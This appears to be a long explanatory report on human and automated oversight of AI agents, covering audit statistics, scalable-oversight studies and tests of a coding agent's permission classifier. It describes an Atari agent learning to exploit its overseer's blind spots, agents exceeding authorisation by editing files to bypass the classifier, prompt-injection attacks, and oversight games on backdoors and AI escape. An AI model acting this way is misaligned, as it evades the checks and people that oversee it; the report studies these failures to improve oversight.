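In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried an early version of automated review on agents learning to play Atari games. A person watched the agent play at reduced speed and blocked any move that would cause a "catastrophe", such as moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong. The software substituted a safe move and penalised the agent. After about four hours, the researchers trained a model, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then took over from the person, and the game returned to full speed.

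The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, where the forbidden moves were easy to recognise. It had to stay in place permanently, because an agent that had mastered Pong still attempted a forbidden move about once every hundred games.

The Blocker did less well in Road Runner, where dying counted as a catastrophe and could happen in many ways. It reduced deaths from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames but never to zero. An earlier version worked well at first, but after 16 million frames deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent could score more points by dying, so training in effect rewarded it for finding the Blocker's mistakes, and it eventually reached situations unlike the Blocker's training examples.

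Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour with a simple formula:

time = seconds per judgement × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. Catastrophes were common because the agent was a beginner. If it had already learned to avoid most of them, and they appeared in only one observation in 100,000, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the estimate was at least a year. Teaching a machine to recognise dangerous actions from examples therefore takes longer when the agent is already fairly safe.

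A modern classifier can start from rules written in plain English, so nobody has to label many examples of dangerous actions first. But the shortage of real examples makes the classifier hard to test. Anthropic's first published tests used 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions but only 52 real dangerous ones, because nobody can collect a real example until an agent attempts something dangerous in a real session.

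### Measuring what the reviewer misses

An organisation that depends on an automated reviewer needs to know the reviewer's miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that it allows. Claude Code lists blocked actions so that the user can let the agent retry one. This corrects needless blocks, but the list can't be used to measure the miss rate because it omits dangerous actions that the classifier allowed. Complaints cover only the mistakes that somebody noticed. A random audit avoids both problems by giving every allowed action a known chance of inspection.

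Suppose a company's agents propose 100,000 actions in a month and the automated reviewer blocks 1,000. Auditors read 500 of the 99,000 allowed actions, chosen at random, and find 5 that the reviewer should have stopped. That is 1 per cent, so about 990 dangerous actions probably got through. The auditors also read 100 of the blocked actions and judge 80 of them dangerous, which suggests about 800 correct blocks. The reviewer has missed roughly 990 of 1,790 dangerous actions, or 55 per cent, even though about 99 per cent of the actions it allowed were safe.

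Because the auditors found only five misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 75 per cent. Finding 50 misses in a sample of 5,000 would narrow the range to roughly 48 to 62 per cent. Even the small sample shows that the reviewer misses a large share of dangerous actions. The precision depends on how many actions the auditors read and hardly at all on how many the agents took. Reading 500 actions would be about as informative if the agents had taken ten million, just as a poll of a thousand people works about as well in a large country as in a small one.

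Small samples are less useful when dangerous actions are very rare. If one allowed action in 10,000 is dangerous, an auditor who reads 500 will probably find none. By the 3/n rule, finding none in 500 shows only that the rate is probably below 0.6 per cent, which could still mean almost 600 dangerous actions a month. Auditors can read a larger share of risky actions, such as deletions and payments, and adjust the totals to account for the uneven sampling. They can also plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions and count how many the reviewer blocks.

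An engineer with 200 minutes a day for oversight could spend 150 of them on ten escalated actions and 50 on ten chosen at random from those the automated reviewer allowed. After 30 working days she would have checked 300 allowed actions. If all of them were safe, she could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of allowed actions were dangerous.

Auditors also have to agree on what counts as dangerous. Turan had three AI personas label the same 125 actions. The pragmatic one labeled 87 safe, while the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Overall agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Human auditors may agree more closely, but they should still write down their standard before reading.

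### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

Claude Code's classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable than some of the models whose actions it checks. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) study how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and measured how success depended on each side's general ability.

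They rated ability with the Elo system from chess. If the ratings predict results well, the stronger side wins ten times out of eleven when the gap is 400 points. They then calculated what would happen if overseers bridged that gap in stages. A trusted weak model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee a stronger one still. These are the chances that the whole chain succeeds at a 400-point gap, with the best number of stages for each game:

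| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help a group work out which player is secretly against it | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw that another model has put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

A debate judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so debate is not clearly an exception. Adding stages makes each gap smaller, but every stage has to succeed. Three stages that each work 90 per cent of the time will all succeed only 73 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues found that a single stage was best in games that strongly favour the opponent.

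These figures are not forecasts for a product like auto mode. The games are simple, and the researchers told the models to act as opponents. They also calculated the results for several stages from tests of single stages, assuming that failures at different stages were independent. Anthropic tuned its classifier mainly for agents that misunderstand a request or do more than the user wanted, and such agents aren't trying to defeat it. The study is better evidence about agents that are trying to defeat oversight, and its results for those agents are discouraging.

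In the Debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained little. In the Backdoor Code game, general ability helped the side hiding the flaw more than the side looking for it. An organisation should therefore give its reviewer tasks that favour the reviewer where it can. For example, recognising that a command would erase a shared folder is probably easier than finding one hidden flaw in a thousand lines of code.

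In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), an organisation chooses an acceptable rate of violations, and software adjusts the overseers' caution as results come in. With a target of 10 per cent, the paper reports a rate of 9.7 per cent in a coding test, where weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent instructed to insert security flaws, and 10.9 per cent in a test based on text adventure games. However, the mathematical guarantee assumes that somebody observes the outcome of every step, while auditors see only a sample and sometimes misjudge it. A 10 per cent violation rate would also be far too high for a company's main database.

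### When the reviewer and the agent make the same mistake

Two AI models may have the same weaknesses, especially if one company trained both. Suppose an agent misreads a date and proposes a wrong deletion once in 1,000 actions, and the model reviewing its actions misses one wrong deletion in ten. If their mistakes are independent, a wrong deletion goes through once in 10,000 actions. If the reviewer misreads the same dates in the same way, it approves every wrong deletion and the rate stays at one in 1,000.

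Developers sometimes use closely related models both to do the work and to review it. In a presentation called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) described an OpenAI system in which the same model writes and reviews code. When Claude Code's usual classifier model is unavailable, the model running the session may review its own actions. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. An overeager agent makes much the same mistake when it interprets an instruction too broadly.

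Defenders of automated review reply that the reviewer can have different information and a different task, even if it runs on the same model as the agent. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous. Anthropic also withholds the files and web pages the agent has read, in case they contain hostile instructions. The classifier did worse when Anthropic included this material. Their tasks also differ. An agent that meets an access error is trying to get past it and may use a password it finds, whereas the reviewer only has to judge whether the user permitted that.

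Withholding information from the classifier can leave it unable to tell whether the agent looked up a job's name or invented it. It also doesn't help when the agent and the classifier misread dates in the same way. To catch that error, the classifier needs independent evidence, such as a direct count of the affected orders, or at least a second opinion from another developer's model. Random audits of allowed actions can show how serious the problem is, because any dangerous action they find is one that both the agent and the classifier got wrong.

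### Who checks the checker

If a machine checks the agents, that machine also needs checking, which could require an endless chain of checkers. The usual reply is that people can end the chain because they have far less to read at that point. In the audit example, the automated reviewer read 100,000 actions and the auditors read 600. The auditors also have more time for each action because no agent is waiting for their answer.

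Correcting an automated reviewer can also achieve much more than correcting single actions. After the early Road Runner Blocker failed, Saunders and colleagues searched its 20,000 training frames for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes fixing mistakes, and retrained it. The death rate fell by a factor of 20. A person working at the speed of the Pong overseer could have judged only 1,500 frames individually in those 20 minutes.

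A mistake in the reviewer spreads just as widely. If an administrator means to add a rule to Claude Code's classifier but replaces the built-in list, she can remove protections from every session that uses her settings. Anthropic provides one command that prints the rules in force and another that uses an AI model to criticise an organisation's own rules. The second can find ambiguous wording, but somebody has to check its output too.

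Anthropic recommends fixed deny rules for actions that must never happen, which block an action before it reaches the classifier. Foster would likewise enforce the most important limits in a small mechanism outside the AI model, much like the monitors in run-time assurance. Automated review then handles only the actions those limits allow.

Auditors have to repeat their work because automated reviewers change. Anthropic's classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6 when the company first described it. It now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, and several later versions added new rules. An audit of the old classifier is weak evidence about the new one. Auditors also need the authority to act on what they find. If the reviewer is missing half of the dangerous actions, the auditors must be able to send more actions to people or take the agents out of service, even when that delays work the company wants done.

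## The case for holding institutions responsible instead of individual reviewers

Suppose an engineer has to approve all 400 of a coding agent's daily commands, and she lets through a deletion that destroys customers' records. Her name is in the log, but her managers decided how many commands she had to read, turned down her request for a second reviewer, and bought the agent without testing it on their database. Some critics of human review think such cases are the predictable result of requiring a reviewer. They argue that the requirement makes an unsafe system look acceptable, and that when the system fails, the blame goes to somebody who could hardly have prevented the harm. They want the organisation that chose the system to be held responsible, and to show beforehand that both the system and its human review work.

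### How a reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions that machines make alone, fourteen stress that officials are free to overrule the machine, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that these policies are flawed because research suggests people are mostly bad at the checking they require. Green also argues that because the policies sound reassuring, agencies can adopt systems they would otherwise have had to improve or abandon.

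One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court knew of concerns about errors and bias in the program but still let judges consider its scores in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion and received a written list of the concerns. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and has to be good enough for sentencing if it does. The ruling is less contradictory than he suggests, since a score can be one factor among several without deciding the outcome. But relying on the judge's discretion doesn't establish that the score is accurate or that a prediction should lengthen a sentence.

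In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. At that rate, 960 of every 1,000 matches are wrong, so a detective who rejected nine-tenths of the wrong matches and kept every right one would still pursue 96 wrong matches and only 40 right ones.

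The department could reply that a match is only a lead, and that a lead may still be useful if it is right 4 per cent of the time. That is reasonable if officers always look for other evidence before arresting anyone. But the department would have to show that they do, and Green wants agencies to provide this kind of proof before they adopt a system.

He also describes how leaders can take credit for a system without accepting responsibility for it. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When critics objected, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

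### Who absorbs the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the people who built or bought it. In 2015, Elish and Tim Hwang had called such a person a "liability sponge" because she soaks up legal and moral responsibility.

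*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how the US Navy destroyer USS John S. McCain hit another vessel in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system often went wrong, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He didn't know that this switched off safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The notice showing which station was steering was in such small type that neither helmsman noticed the mistake, and the ship turned unexpectedly. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed almost half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers, though after surveying crews it decided to replace the touchscreen controls with a physical wheel and throttles.

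Blame can also move back to the institution. Boeing at first blamed the pilots for two crashes of its 737 Max in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Investigators then found a design flaw in an automatic flight-control system. They also found that Boeing had misled the aviation regulator about the system, so pilots' training materials lacked important information. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. The securities regulator penalised Knight Capital for a failure that began with a technician's mistake. In both cases, officials with legal powers had investigated the organisation as well as the person who acted last before the failure.

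### What the reviewer is there to do

Crootof and colleagues think human reviewers can be useful, but they object that lawmakers put people into automated systems without saying what for. Lawmakers notice something machines do badly, add a person who does it well, and assume the combination will have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old way of dividing work by listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at".

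"Humans in the Loop" lists nine jobs that a person overseeing an automated system may have. She might correct mistakes, take over when the system breaks down, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or take responsibility for it. She might also slow the system down, help people use it, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or just be there to show that somebody has done something about the risk.

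A reviewer may be there to correct errors, explain decisions or absorb liability, and each job needs a different design. To correct errors, she must be able to change the result. To explain a decision, she needs to know how the machine reached it but need not be able to change it. To absorb liability, she needs no power over the result. A single sign-off may therefore satisfy a rule without serving the rule's purpose.

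Even a reviewer with formal authority may be unable to use it. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before prescribing certain drugs, including opioids. The company behind one of these algorithms insists that its score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high-risk score may face prosecution if something goes wrong, so she has a strong reason to follow the score even when she thinks it is mistaken.

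Crootof and colleagues want regulators to look at the whole arrangement, including training, workload, screen design and the reviewer's standing in the organisation. American rail regulators already do some of this by requiring designers of automatic train-stopping systems to allow for how much information an operator can process. By contrast, the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act required users of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions on oversight, but not to train overseers or manage their fatigue. The final Act improves on this by requiring organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It still does not require organisations to show that their overseers catch mistakes.

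### When checking the work means doing it again

Good working conditions may not be enough if the reviewer's task makes no economic sense. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) makes this argument about policing. An older, specialised program might produce a risk score, and an officer adds context that the program lacks. But a language model can write the whole analysis. To find a mistake in it, the officer has to know the right analysis already or work it out herself, so the model saves her little effort unless she leaves its work unverified.

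Suppose an officer needs two and a half hours to read a case file and half an hour to summarise it. A model writes the summary in a minute, and she reads it in ten. If the model has left out a neighbour's statement, she can discover this only by reading the file. Reading both the summary and the file takes two hours and forty minutes, which saves her twenty minutes. If she reads only the summary, she saves two hours and fifty minutes but misses the omission.

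The dilemma is weaker where an answer is easier to check than to find. An engineer can count the rows a command would delete much faster than she could write the command, and a lawyer can look up a citation in a minute. Relins and Birks point to a study in which code that passed automatic tests was often still unfit for use, but partial checks can still catch serious mistakes. The claim that oversight and productivity are incompatible is therefore too strong for tasks like these. It is most convincing for summaries and assessments, where the worst error may be an omission.

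If a police force audited one summary in ten, it would spend an average of sixteen minutes per summary and still not protect the people in the other nine cases. The force also cannot easily reserve full checks for important documents, because a routine incident summary becomes important when a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection.

Relins and Birks would therefore pause operational use of general-purpose models in policing until researchers have developed ways to test them for particular police tasks. An independent body would oversee this work, and forces would prefer specialised tools where those could do the job. They do not estimate how much officers' time a pause would take up, or compare the models' mistakes with those of overworked officers.

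### Proof before use

Green would make an agency justify a system before it can rely on human review to make the system acceptable. His procedure for high-stakes government decisions has several steps:

1. The agency rules out uses that would be unjust however accurate the system was. Green puts police facial recognition in this category.
2. It considers how much individual judgment the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm can make most decisions that follow clear rules. People should decide alone if the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of judgment. In mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.
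3. It tests people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public in a laboratory, because this is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use it.
4. It publishes the results and a plan for monitoring the system in use. It may start only after the public or an elected body has approved.

The last step has a precedent in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Since 2018, city departments there have had to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's approval.

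The joint test matters because an agency can learn little about the combination by testing the algorithm alone. If caseworkers make 12 mistakes in 100 cases, an algorithm makes 8, and caseworkers overseeing the algorithm make 10, then the algorithm has helped the caseworkers, but their oversight has made its decisions less accurate. The agency might still keep the caseworkers so that claimants can explain themselves to a person, but it could not honestly describe their oversight as protection against error.

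Such tests are much harder for AI agents than for a program that produces one score. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and testing long sequences is expensive. Agents can also change after the test. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements. Under Green's procedure, an agency that could not produce the evidence could not use the system. That may be right for arrests or child protection, but it is a demanding requirement for a company that uses an agent to organise its own files.

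It can also be unclear which institution should provide the proof. One company may train the model, a second build an agent with it, and a third give the agent access to customers' accounts. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a problem of many hands, and argue that requiring providers to disclose information to one another does not solve it. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, and warns that contracts limiting liability can distance companies from the harm caused by the AI products they create. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) urges lawmakers not to scapegoat reviewers for failures that are often outside their control.

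Holding institutions responsible could leave no person responsible, since shareholders or taxpayers end up paying the fines. One remedy is to make a named senior person responsible. American securities rules, for example, require a broker's chief executive to certify its trading controls every year. Green would not excuse reviewers completely, but would judge them by what they could reasonably have done with the system their leaders gave them. A detective who ignored an obvious alibi would still be at fault, even if his chief was more to blame for buying the system.

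### Redesigning the reviewer's job

Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this criticism but want to repair human oversight. They think agents need supervision while they work because tests beforehand cannot cover everything. They worry that supervision wears down the attention and skill it requires, or, in their words, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They want developers and employers to treat the reviewer's mental needs as seriously as the agent's abilities.

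Some of their proposals deliberately add steps to the review. Before the engineer sees an agent's recommendation, she might have to record which orders she would delete. At a high-stakes step, the software might ask her what assumption her approval depends on. These extra steps are practical only for selected decisions. Spending two more minutes on each of ten unusual commands takes twenty minutes a day, but doing so for all 400 commands would take more than thirteen hours.

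Other proposals are for her employer, which could rotate her between reviewing the agent and other work, split long shifts between her and her colleagues, and have her regularly do the underlying task without AI so that she still knows what a good result looks like. She should not benefit personally from approving the agent's work, and output targets should not penalize careful review.

Employers could also measure whether the oversight is working. If review times fall while approval rates stay the same, the engineer may have stopped reading. Employers can plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether she notices them, and give her a break or retraining if she misses too many. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance. If managers used the results to discipline her instead of reducing her workload, they would again make her a crumple zone.

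Poor oversight could also affect how the agents behave. If a developer trains a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the model may learn to write confident summaries that leave out awkward details. The developer would then have unintentionally made the reviewer's job harder.

Mitchell and colleagues draw most of these ideas from research on automation and human attention, and add a few of their own. They have not tested the ideas together on people supervising agents, and they note early evidence that users may dislike systems that discourage overreliance. Green agrees that asking for a person's judgment before showing the machine's can help. But he doubts that training or design can fully solve the problem, and adds that even an excellent reviewer could make an unjust system harder to oppose.

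### Who can stop a single wrong decision?

The obvious worry about holding institutions responsible is that it works too slowly to stop harm in progress. A successful lawsuit against a police department does not get an innocent man out of a cell that night, and a published test does not stop an agent that is deleting the wrong database table. Gardhouse and colleagues make the related point that regulators' occasional checks do not equip them to intervene while an agent is acting.

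A right of appeal has the same weakness. Green himself criticises laws that rely on human review after the event, because people must first suffer the harm, then know they can complain and have the means to do so. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and if they didn't reply, the state could start taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Michigan later reversed about 44,000 cases and refunded $21 million, but only after people had gone without the money.

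Defenders of institutional responsibility can reply that proof before use, a live veto and a right of appeal do different work. Roughly, the harm that remains is

N × p × (1 − c) × (1 − au) × H

Here N is the number of decisions, p is the share that are wrong, c is the share of wrong decisions the reviewer catches, and H is the harm from one wrong decision. The variable a is the share of uncaught wrong decisions that people successfully appeal, and u is the share of the harm that a successful appeal undoes. Testing and redesign reduce p, or lead the agency to reduce N to zero. A veto reduces harm through c, and an appeal does so through a and u.

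Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and 5 per cent are wrong. Its reviewers catch 40 per cent of the 500 mistakes, which leaves 300. A third of the people affected appeal successfully and recover 90 per cent of what they lost. The remaining harm equals that of 210 uncorrected mistakes. Halving the error rate would reduce it to 105, and so would raising the catch rate to 70 per cent. If the harm is permanent, appeals recover nothing, so all 300 mistakes count in full. Appeals also don't help when an agent deletes a database, because there is no decision about a particular person to contest.

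Holding institutions responsible does not by itself put anyone in a position to stop a wrong decision in time, but it doesn't require removing a reviewer who can. Green rejects simply dropping human oversight, and his procedure allows a live reviewer where tests show that she is effective. If she isn't, and a mistake would be permanent, the consistent conclusion is that the agency should not automate the decision.

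Michigan's record shows why an agency needs to ask separately whether a reviewer helps and whether the system is fit to use. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit found that 93 per cent of MiDAS's fully automatic fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but the reviewers probably prevented many false accusations. Michigan later agreed to have a person involved in every fraud finding. Even then, if reviewers did no better than before, more than four in ten of the people they accused would be innocent.

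## How well people and automated reviewers catch dangerous actions

The arguments for approval gates, automated review and proof before use all depend on how many dangerous actions a reviewer stops. In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison of human reviewers and its coding agent's automated reviewer.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in an environment built for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval was harmless because only the text had changed. Anthropic also had auto mode judge the same commands.

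The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent, while auto mode stopped 937, or 89 per cent. The testers got worse as their sessions went on, stopping about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Approval fatigue may explain the decline, but it cannot be the main problem, because the testers let through about 83 per cent of dangerous commands even early in their sessions. If that figure holds elsewhere, shorter shifts would help only a little.

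Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the average doesn't show whether every tester has about a one-in-seven chance of noticing one, or whether a seventh of testers are careful and notice nearly every dangerous command. In the second case, a company could do much better by choosing its reviewers well.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have approved commands more freely than an engineer would on her employer's database. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and it chose clearly dangerous commands, which should be the easiest to catch.

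A reviewer that blocked every action would catch all the dangerous ones, so the rate of false alarms matters too. The August comparison doesn't report that rate, but in a test by Anthropic, an earlier version of auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents.

Inattention probably also helps explain why Claude Code's users reject only 3 per cent of single commands but 39 per cent of plans. Users may still rely on plans too much. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

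By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had already written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For these users, the realistic alternative to auto mode is often no review.

### How much a person adds to the machine

Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

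| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or auto mode could stop a command, they would together have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent. Adding a person to auto mode therefore raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point, and each extra catch took roughly 175 reviews.

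The testers caught 14.6 per cent of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2 per cent of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of 6. With so few cases, the true rate for the missed commands could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent, which is still lower than the rate for the blocked ones. Perhaps the commands that auto mode missed also looked less alarming to people.

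In the earlier example, where each wrong deletion cost $200,000, a reviewer who caught half of them saved $100 per review. At the testers' catch rate, she would save about $27. If auto mode were also checking, her review would save only about $1.14 more, which is less than the cost of five minutes of her time. But if each mistake cost $20 million, her review would save about $114 more, even with auto mode checking. This fits Anthropic's advice that people should keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems.

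If the software stopped a command only when both the tester and auto mode objected, it would have stopped just 137, or 13 per cent. A person who can overrule the machine's blocks could therefore do much more harm than one who can only add to them. In practice, someone who knew that a machine had blocked a command would probably look at it more carefully than these testers, who had no such warning.

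### Why measured miss rates run from 6 to 81 per cent

Auto mode's miss rate varies widely between tests. In March 2026, Anthropic tested an early version on real mistakes by its agents and on artificial attempts to leak data. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later attacked auto mode in a two-week pilot. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the version in use in April 2026 on deliberately ambiguous requests.

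| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, after Anthropic's changes | Not stated | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real mistakes by agents at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests: actions the classifier checked | 91 | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous requests: all unsafe actions | 142 | 81.0% |

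The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 actions, which an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

It also reflects a choice about false alarms. The classifier's quick first stage, used alone, missed only 6.6 per cent of these actions but wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. Adding the slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised the miss rate to 17 per cent. Anthropic wrote that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". The August results are consistent with this, because most of the testers were evidently not careful.

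Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Since that total includes attacks Anthropic had studied, the results on the unseen set are better evidence that the changes would help against new attacks.

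Ji and colleagues built tests in which an honest agent could easily exceed its authorisation. In one, a user asks an agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", but other people have jobs with very similar names. The researchers decided in advance which jobs the user had authorised the agent to cancel. They ran 128 such requests and had an AI model judge whether each action was safe. A human checker agreed with the model on 44 of 50 actions.

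Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, and 51 of these were edits to files in the project folder. Auto mode doesn't check such edits because a developer can usually review and undo them. In these tests, however, the files recorded which jobs and stored objects existed. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it edited the file instead, which cancelled the job without going through the classifier.

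The other 91 unsafe actions did reach the classifier, which blocked 27 of them (30 per cent). It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it checked (32 per cent), so on these tasks it was no better than chance at telling safe actions from unsafe ones. Some of the false alarms are repeats, because the agent retried blocked restarts one at a time. The poor result is understandable, because the classifier isn't shown what the agent found when it looked up the jobs and so often can't determine whose job the agent is about to cancel.

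Auto mode didn't do much better when the stakes were higher. On tasks involving production systems or other shared resources, its miss rate fell from 88 to 75 per cent, but its false alarm rate rose from 9 to 35 per cent. It flagged more actions overall, including ones the user had authorised.

Ji and colleagues say their results are not comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent figure, which comes from ordinary work. They deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they tested a version that Anthropic has since changed. Their 81 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails today. The 89 per cent catch rate comes from clearly dangerous commands, so it is also a poor guide to performance on ambiguous requests.

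An organisation's miss rate depends on what share of the dangerous actions it faces are ambiguous. Suppose auto mode misses 11 per cent of clear dangers and 70 per cent of ambiguous ones. It will then miss about 17 per cent overall if one danger in ten is ambiguous, and about 40 per cent if half are.

This test had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would have done better than the classifier. An engineer knows which jobs are hers, but the classifier often doesn't. She might catch many of its mistakes if she read the job's name, or she might approve the command as readily as Anthropic's testers did.

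### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It included only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions.

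These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 caused serious harm, and the systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 sessions in manual mode and 2,600 in auto mode, including those 63 in each, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Users also chose their own mode, and people who approve actions manually may do so because their work is riskier. The comparison is encouraging for auto mode, but much weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

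Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads, hoping to make the agent send out private data. At Anthropic's request, the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried 72 such attacks ten times each on several AI models. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with auto mode off, fewer than one in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so it is hard to tell from this test how much auto mode's reviewer contributed.

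The test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19 per cent of the time when the model had full access to the computer, and 5.8 per cent with OpenAI's automated review. The review and its restrictions stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would have worked. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, agrees that constant approval prompts don't keep people safe, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He describes an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download model files with an ordinary-looking command. The downloaded program then steals the user's data. A human or automated reviewer who reads only the command has little reason to object. Willison would rather limit what data and tools the agent can reach.

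Auto mode is awkward to test independently because Anthropic hasn't released it as a separate program. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, had to instruct Claude Code to propose each action for auto mode to judge. When the instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action, presumably because it treated the message as permission. The study then moved the instruction to the system prompt, where developers set an agent's general behaviour, but had to leave out any action that Claude Code never proposed.

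### When reviewers overrule good advice

A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting a machine's correct decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found this in an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game that tested whether they repaid money. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

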